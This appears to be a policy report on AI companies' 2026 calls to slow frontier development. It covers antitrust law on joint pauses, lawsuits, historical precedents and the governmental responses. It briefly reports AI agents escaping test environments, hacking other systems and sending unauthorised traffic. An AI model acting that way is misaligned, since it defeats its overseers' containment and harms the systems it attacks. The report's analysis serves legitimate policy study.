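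EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists other ways the leaders might gain from a slowdown. It could delay stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Limits on chip exports could hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leaders would also have time to recover what they had spent on existing models. Finally, safety would be a convenient excuse if progress was stalling anyway. This last explanation now looks weak because METR found that progress sped up during 2026, but the others remain plausible.

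### What would make a request believable

A company's request to be restrained is more convincing if the company loses money by making it, but the loss has to be large compared with what the company would gain if the government agreed. Suppose a favourable law would add 5%, or $87.5 billion, to the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading. The company could spend $5 billion on delaying its next model, purely to look sincere, and still gain $82.5 billion. OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's six-week delay are better evidence of sincerity than an essay would be, but the sacrifices were too small to rule out self-interest.

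A company could better prove that it wants to be restrained by stopping AI development altogether until the government acted, but even a sincere company might not risk stopping alone. So if a company carries on after the government refuses its request, that doesn't show it was lying.

It also matters whom the rule would restrain. If a law froze every company at its present level, a leader that was six months ahead would keep that lead when the freeze ended, so a leader that asks for a freeze may be protecting it. A leader that asks for a ceiling at its own level is giving up a valuable lead, because the others could catch up. But a sincere leader might still prefer the freeze, because a ceiling would be worse for safety if the followers had weaker safeguards.

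The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's essay within a day. Their support is some evidence against the idea that he designed his plan to keep Anthropic ahead of them, but not against the idea that the four large companies want to stay ahead of everyone else.

Outside verification would help most if the verifiers were really independent. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires bank supervision and backs the requirement with fines. Without such backing, he says, the arrangement would look more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earned, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs there.

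Karpf also cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR did publicly criticise Anthropic's August risk report, so an evaluator can still embarrass a company without having authority of its own. But Anthropic also decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see.

Even if a company asks for limits that would badly hurt its own business, the request proves only that the company believes in the danger, and it could be mistaken. Officials would have much less need to guess at the company's motives if they could examine its test results and incident logs themselves.

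### How competition law treats a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition law of 1890, reflects this suspicion. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not decisions that companies make separately. OpenAI could stop training in August and Anthropic could delay its next model in the autumn without legal difficulty, but the same delays might have been illegal if the companies had promised them to each other.

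Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Lawyers could argue about which treatment a joint pause deserves. It would limit the supply of new models, but the companies would keep selling the old ones, and they would describe the pause as a safety standard.

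The rule of reason leaves less room for safety arguments than its name suggests. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, a choice that "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

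If AI companies defended a pause by saying that competition between them had become dangerous, they would be making nearly the same argument that the engineers lost. They might do better to argue that safety makes their products more attractive to customers, a benefit courts can consider. But that argument leaves out most of the people a catastrophe would harm, because they aren't customers.

No court has ruled on a pause that begins with a failed test and ends when the developer has fixed the problem. Such a pause would be much narrower than the engineers' rule, which covered every project, dangerous or not, and had no end date.

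Courts let competitors write safety standards together if the process is fair. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the national electrical code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of it, and they won by four votes. Eight years later, the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust claim against the largest of these makers. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Enforcers therefore have good reason to look closely when competitors say they need to cooperate for everyone's safety.

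The legal risk of a pause therefore depends on how the companies arrange it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should stop work on it and the others should stop work on similar models. They described four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
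- The developers agree in advance to pause together.
- One auditor tests all the developers' models, and they agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires tests and pauses.

An advance agreement between companies to pause is the easiest kind for an antitrust plaintiff to challenge. Alaga and Schuett suggest that involving a third party, such as an auditor who passes on the warning, could avoid some of the antitrust problems. A legal requirement to pause would avoid most of them, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court established in 1961, companies can also lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly ask the government for a moratorium, even though antitrust law might not allow them to agree on one themselves.

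### Letters, guidance and waivers

Companies that are unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to reply within seven days to companies that wanted to work together on the emergency.

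A letter covers only the conduct the companies described, and the department can change its mind. It doesn't bind judges, state attorneys general or customers, who can collect three times their losses if they win an antitrust case. A letter could reassure companies that want to compare test results, but it would reassure companies that had agreed to stop training much less.

The companies had no general guidance when they needed it. At the very end of the Biden administration, the two agencies had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. They were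 still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Uncertainty about enforcement can be enough to stop companies from cooperating, and it may discourage careful companies most. An article in Lawfare argued that cautious companies may hold back merely because they think enforcers might act, and that this is dangerous in an industry where competition already encourages cutting corners on safety.

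An antitrust waiver could go further than a letter, but how far depends on who grants it. If the agencies only promised not to sue, customers and states still could, and blocking those suits would generally take an act of Congress. Lawfare suggested the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks as a model. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill.

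Amodei asked for less than that. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which might not cover an agreement to slow down. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, took a similar view of joint safety work. He argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies had more room than the debate suggested, and that several existing routes offered different degrees of protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) were harsher. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they called the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too proposed a way to hold safety talks in the meantime.

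Even a broad waiver would only permit an agreement. It would not give any company a reason to join, or make those that joined comply.

### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

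The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, whereas cartels usually meet in private. Amodei proposed coordination, Altman and Musk wrote that they agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which executives from three of the companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since that month. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the plaintiffs even quote Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Asking publicly for permission to coordinate can therefore alert customers' lawyers that a company may need it.

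The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for steady improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable for a year. They would lose $120 million in total, and the companies could owe triple that, or $360 million, which frontier developers could afford. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could matter more because it would order the companies to stop coordinating.

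The plaintiffs face two difficulties. Separate statements of support are not necessarily an agreement, since executives can endorse the same essay without promising each other anything. The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged deal was too recent to have affected any product on sale, and the new models released in the autumn won't make it easier to show that customers received less.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The suit therefore opposes joint restraint only when the companies arrange it without the government.

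When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the companies had not responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No judge had yet allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers.

### What the antitrust experts thought

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. It published their answers on 17 November. The panel spans seven administrations and includes former leaders of both antitrust enforcement agencies, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt Report* (2025).

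The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption. Hardly any wanted Congress to write one, partly because technology and politics change faster than statutes do. Most welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies, and several recommended business review letters or advisory opinions. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

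Despite this agreement, the experts disagreed about the law, and guidance may not settle the dispute. Some thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. One doubted it because the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably stops agencies and courts from accepting less competition in exchange for other benefits. If that expert is right, the agencies could say they won't sue over a pause, but they couldn't promise that a court would find it lawful.

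The Chamber published anonymous quotations and no count of votes, so the survey is only a guide to opinion among a few well-informed people. The question also combined slowing development with coordinating releases, and courts might treat the two differently. One expert thought the choice between exemption and guidance missed the point. This expert wrote that the major developers had already proved that their incentives don't protect the public, and that the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

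### Four earlier requests

Industries and scientists have asked for limits on their own work before, and some of those limits lasted.

| Request | What the askers stood to lose | What government did | How long the halt held |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarette makers, 1969: end broadcast advertising | Their main advertising medium, on which they spent over $200 million a year | Congress banned the advertisements and gave no antitrust exemption | Since January 1971 |
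| DuPont, 1986: international limits on CFCs | About 2% of the company's sales | Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later turned its limits into a phase-out | Still in force |
| Amazon, 2020: rules on facial recognition | Sales to a small number of known police customers | Congress passed no such rules during the year Amazon allowed | Amazon extended it indefinitely in 2021 |
| Eleven scientists, 1974: defer some genetic experiments | Time, and perhaps credit for discoveries | The National Institutes of Health wrote safety guidelines | About seven months, followed by a controlled restart |

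The cigarette makers' offer to stop broadcast advertising is the closest legal parallel to the AI companies' request. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the manufacturers would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970, or sooner if broadcasters released them from their contracts. He asked for protection from antitrust law so that they could do it together. Each company had been advertising largely because the others did, and all of them could save money by stopping at once.

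They also had a less public-spirited reason. Since 1967 regulators had required stations to broadcast free anti-smoking messages, roughly one for every three cigarette advertisements. When the advertisements ended, most of the messages ended too. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970, then rose by about 4% over the next three years. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking more than the advertisements increased it.

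Congress gave the cigarette companies a law that applied to all of them, which is what a sincere AI company should want. The law has lasted partly because anyone with a television could spot a violation, and partly because it suited the companies. It restricted only how they marketed cigarettes, whereas a pause in AI training would restrict the product itself.

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, which amounted to a conditional pause with a vague trigger. It spent the next decade arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough. In 1986 it supported international limits, after opposing rules for the United States alone, which would have handed business to foreign competitors. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that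 the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 study, *There's Money in the Air*, that DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs because it would create a market for costlier substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. If they are right, DuPont supported the ban partly out of self-interest. But the danger to the ozone layer was real and the treaty worked, so a government that had refused to act because DuPont might benefit would have made a serious mistake.

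DuPont's support for international limits on CFCs is the most encouraging precedent for a company that wants the same rules in every country. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large, profitable chemical company, while a company such as Anthropic has no business other than AI. Scientists can also detect cheating on CFCs by measuring the air, which wouldn't reveal a secret training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

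Amazon's pause looks most like what AI companies have done so far. In June 2020, amid protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software for a year, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. IBM had left the business two days earlier, and Microsoft announced a similar halt the next day. Clearview AI, a smaller company, kept selling facial recognition to the police, as we would expect from premise 2.

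The halt has cost Amazon little, since the police were never an important source of its revenue. Its limits were also hard to see from outside. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using the same software. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, which covered police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and pointed out that the software has other functions. A pause in "frontier training" would invite similar arguments about what it covered, with far more money at stake.

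Scientists, not firms, called for the 1974 moratorium on some genetic research. Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in June 1976. Congress considered several bills but relied on the guidelines instead.

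EconoTimes argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. The history of the guidelines supports this. Herbert Boyer, one of the eleven signatories, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Early the next year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified for the purpose. They said they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version.

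The AI workers who asked for help with a slowdown in July 2026 resemble Berg's group more than their employers do. But most of the US researchers Berg addressed depended on public grants, which the government could withdraw from anyone who ignored the guidelines, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers.

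## How governments answered the companies' 2026 request

In September 2026 the heads of four rival AI companies called for slower development on the same day, and the president of the United States turned them down the next day. This is the best test of premise 3 so far, because the companies asked openly and at the height of public alarm. But the test is imperfect, because the companies asked for pacing rather than a pause and combined the request with measures against China, and because the government already disliked the man who asked first.

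### What the companies asked for

According to the timeline in Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Amodei posted *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk had signed the 2023 letter but had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Anthropic also rents a lot of data centre capacity from him. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

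Each of the plan's three steps gave governments something to do:

1. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. Governments should require the same of other frontier developers.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would have to make some of this coordination legal, for example through an antitrust waiver.
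3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that those governments comply.

Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei had already asked for much the same in June, before the Hugging Face incident (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*).

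Nobody in this group asked the government to stop training runs. The plan gave no figure for how much progress should slow, but Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is six months, American companies can slow down by six months in total, however dangerous their systems have become. The chip controls in his plan are meant to make room for the slowdown by lengthening the lead. To Beijing, the plan looks like a request that China accept a handicap so that American companies can move more slowly.

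### Trump's refusal and Sacks's dare

When reporters asked Trump on Sunday about the proposed slowdown, he said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for bringing up things he said wouldn't happen.

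On Monday Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). The same day, in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he told a Los Angeles conference that the whole thing was "a hoax".

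Trump's claim about existing powers is partly right. In June the White House had banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), it used export control law because no law deals specifically with AI safety. So the government can stop a model when it wants to. But the ban covered only one company, and officials decided when to impose and lift it. A company that asks for a rule for everyone might reasonably worry that it will be the only one restricted.

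Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", meaning that the request couldn't be genuine. But the request is more believable if the rules would ruin the companies, and not unusual if they wouldn't. Cigarette makers and DuPont had made similar requests.

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, objected more sharply. He supported any company that chose to slow down because its unreleased models frightened it, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they didn't slow down voluntarily, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. He also pointed out that they had a selfish reason for caution, since they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

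Sacks is right that no law stops a single company from slowing down, and liability does give it a reason to. But under his test, companies that slow down alone didn't need the government, and companies that carry on weren't sincere, so no result would justify government help. He leaves out the case the companies were describing, in which each would slow down if the others did but none wants to go first.

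The companies did part of what they had been dared to do. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models that month, and Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next one. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, since by the end of September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

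Other critics focused on who would gain. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz suggested the motive was more defensive, since publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress had begun to see that being tough on AI could win votes.

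### Beijing's reply and the hotline

China's foreign ministry answered on Monday 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and that everyone should promote "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Western coverage gave more attention to the phrase "Cold War playbook", which doesn't appear in Xinhua's short English report of Guo's briefing. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Beijing had used it to describe the calls for a slowdown, and Stan reported a reply from China's commerce ministry under a headline about a Cold War script.

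China objected mainly to the measures aimed at China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the ministry's statement as a response to Amodei's call for Washington to curb Chinese AI. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world. Guo neither ruled out nor offered a slowdown that treats both countries alike, and Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China had similar doubts.

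Trump rejected the plan because he thought the United States would lose its lead, while China rejected it because it thought the plan would lock in that lead. Amodei had tried to satisfy Washington by combining the slowdown with chip controls, but this made agreement with China harder and didn't win Trump over. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that restraint depends on each side trusting its rival to hold back too.

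Later in September, Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States, and the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. But at the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei applauded the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

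A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese hospitals, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. A hotline doesn't limit what either country trains, but it is the only September request concerning China that both governments acted on together. They did so within weeks of denouncing the essay containing the requests.

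### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the name Trump prefers for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Huang, whose company sells chips to most of the others (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the full terms). It runs to a page of text and a page of signatures, and asks for four layers of control:

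1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

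Banks use a similar arrangement to control financial risk, and it could do some good. A second team might have understood the unauthorised traffic from OpenAI's agents sooner than the company's engineers, who took two months. The third layer also resembles Amodei's first step, though it uses visiting auditors instead of evaluators who stay.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. It doesn't limit the speed of development or set a level of risk at which a company has to stop, so a company could have all four layers in place and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Gan's model therefore predicts no change in the race. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

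In one clause, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, which is close to the "safety conversations" for which Amodei had wanted a waiver. The president also signed the document, eleven days after subscribers had sued four of the companies for allegedly coordinating. His signature doesn't change competition law or stop customers from suing, but it would make it awkward for his own officials to prosecute companies for holding the meetings.

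Amodei signed and told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Either reading fits the text, which states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

Within a week, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A government that sees AI mostly as a matter of national power would naturally choose an intelligence chief and a treasury secretary, though they are unusual choices for a safety regulator.

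### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

While the executives had lunch at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill on mandatory safety reviews. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks the request. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected.

The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to enforce technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. These terms come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*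 (2026).

The bill was modest relative to the problem. Its 45-day review depends on a release date, but developers were still testing the models that caused the worst incidents of 2026. A company that kept its strongest model for internal research would never have triggered the review, although the incident reports and safety plans might have caught some of what went wrong.

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns and was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. He thought Warner's version gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He warned against legislating hastily, which was a fair concern because the bill didn't yet have a number.

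China was only one of his reasons, and the dispute over state laws may have been harder to settle. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had been working in mid-September on a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also wanted mandatory testing before deployment. Senators from both parties were prepared to let the government block a dangerous model, but they couldn't agree on what else should be in the law.

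Congress was also running out of time. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) had written in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. On the day of Cruz's objection, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the midterms. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Warner vowed to keep trying, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

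Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, made a version of this argument on the Senate floor. He asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves instead of maximising shareholder profit. Sacks also distrusted the companies, but he concluded that the government shouldn't give them the rules they wanted, while Schatz concluded that it should make the rules compulsory. Distrust of the companies' motives can be a reason to oppose a rule they wrote or to support one they didn't, so it doesn't settle the matter by itself.

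### People who wanted a full stop

Since before Amodei's essay, Senator Bernie Sanders had been pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. In this report's terms, he wanted a moratorium followed by a ban, which is far more than the companies wanted.

Scientists had asked for something similar a year earlier. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the 2025 statement set no minimum length and named no model as a threshold. Nobody has defined how much agreement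 would count as a consensus and so help end the ban, and a company could argue that each new model fell short of superintelligence until it had built one that didn't.

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

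Under California's main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can win an injunction but not damages, so it suits people who want a halt more than people who want money. They must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that spending their own resources to counter a practice can be enough. A bigger obstacle is that California judges can decline such cases if they think a legislature should decide the question because it involves complex policy. Whether the world should stop developing AI is a very clear example of such a question.

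Four of the five defendants are now fighting two suits. The subscribers say the companies broke the law by agreeing to slow down, and the nonprofits say they are breaking it by not stopping. Both sets of plaintiffs use the executives' public statements as evidence, which may discourage other companies from talking openly about danger.

Polls suggest that the public is closer to the scientists than to Trump, but the answers depend on the question:

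| Poll of US adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% support, depending on the wording |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on AI research, worded differently | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop as fast as possible even if it means fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
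| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | How and whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Gallup question comes closest to describing pacing, and it gets by far the most support. But it combines rules with slower development, so someone who cares about data security and has no view on speed would choose the same answer as someone who fears extinction. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the ban its poll asked about, and its 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI one day with people who never would. None of these questions mentioned that China might get ahead, which is the risk Trump talks about most. All four polls came before the summer of 2026, so they can't show what people thought of the companies' request.

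### From a waiver to a law

After the autumn's refusals, Amodei changed what he was asking for. In September he had wanted the government to make room for companies to coordinate. In November he proposed that the government set the pace itself, through a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
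- pacing of the frontier more generally

A statute would avoid the antitrust problem and also cover rivals that had agreed to nothing. The fourth element, which includes the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model in its own research, is the most novel. Even with this element, he was not asking for a pause, which he rejected in the same essay.

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand of a company before that point:

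- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

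Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's list and is the only one with a power to set the pace of AI development. But it could easily take effect after most of the self-improvement it is meant to slow has happened. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it at once, they would begin in July 2028. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems may be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and Amodei gave six to twelve months from September 2026 for a swarm that could take over the internet.

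None of the three would override stronger state laws. That pleases states such as California, but an override is what Cruz and the Trump administration most wanted from federal legislation, and the September draft had offered them one.

### The European Commission's investigations

The European Union already has powers like those Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

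On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked them in the autumn how they contain and test their models.

The Commission's powers may start too late in a model's life. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission can regulate the models that companies release but not the experiments that went wrong. Even if they are wrong, the most the EU can do is fine the companies and keep their models out of Europe. It can't halt a training run in Texas, though losing European customers might persuade a company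 to halt one.

These investigations concern what two companies did earlier in the year, so they aren't really an answer to the September request. But they show that a government can act on AI safety without first deciding whether it believes Amodei.

### Which reasons would outlast this administration

By early December the American government had refused the central request and met parts of the others:

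| What the companies wanted | What they had by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, required by government | A voluntary accord with outside auditors |
| A waiver for safety conversations | No waiver, though the accord has the companies meeting regularly |
| A law on testing, with power to block unsafe models | One bill stopped by an objection and three new proposals |
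| An attempt at agreement with China | A hotline for reporting incidents |

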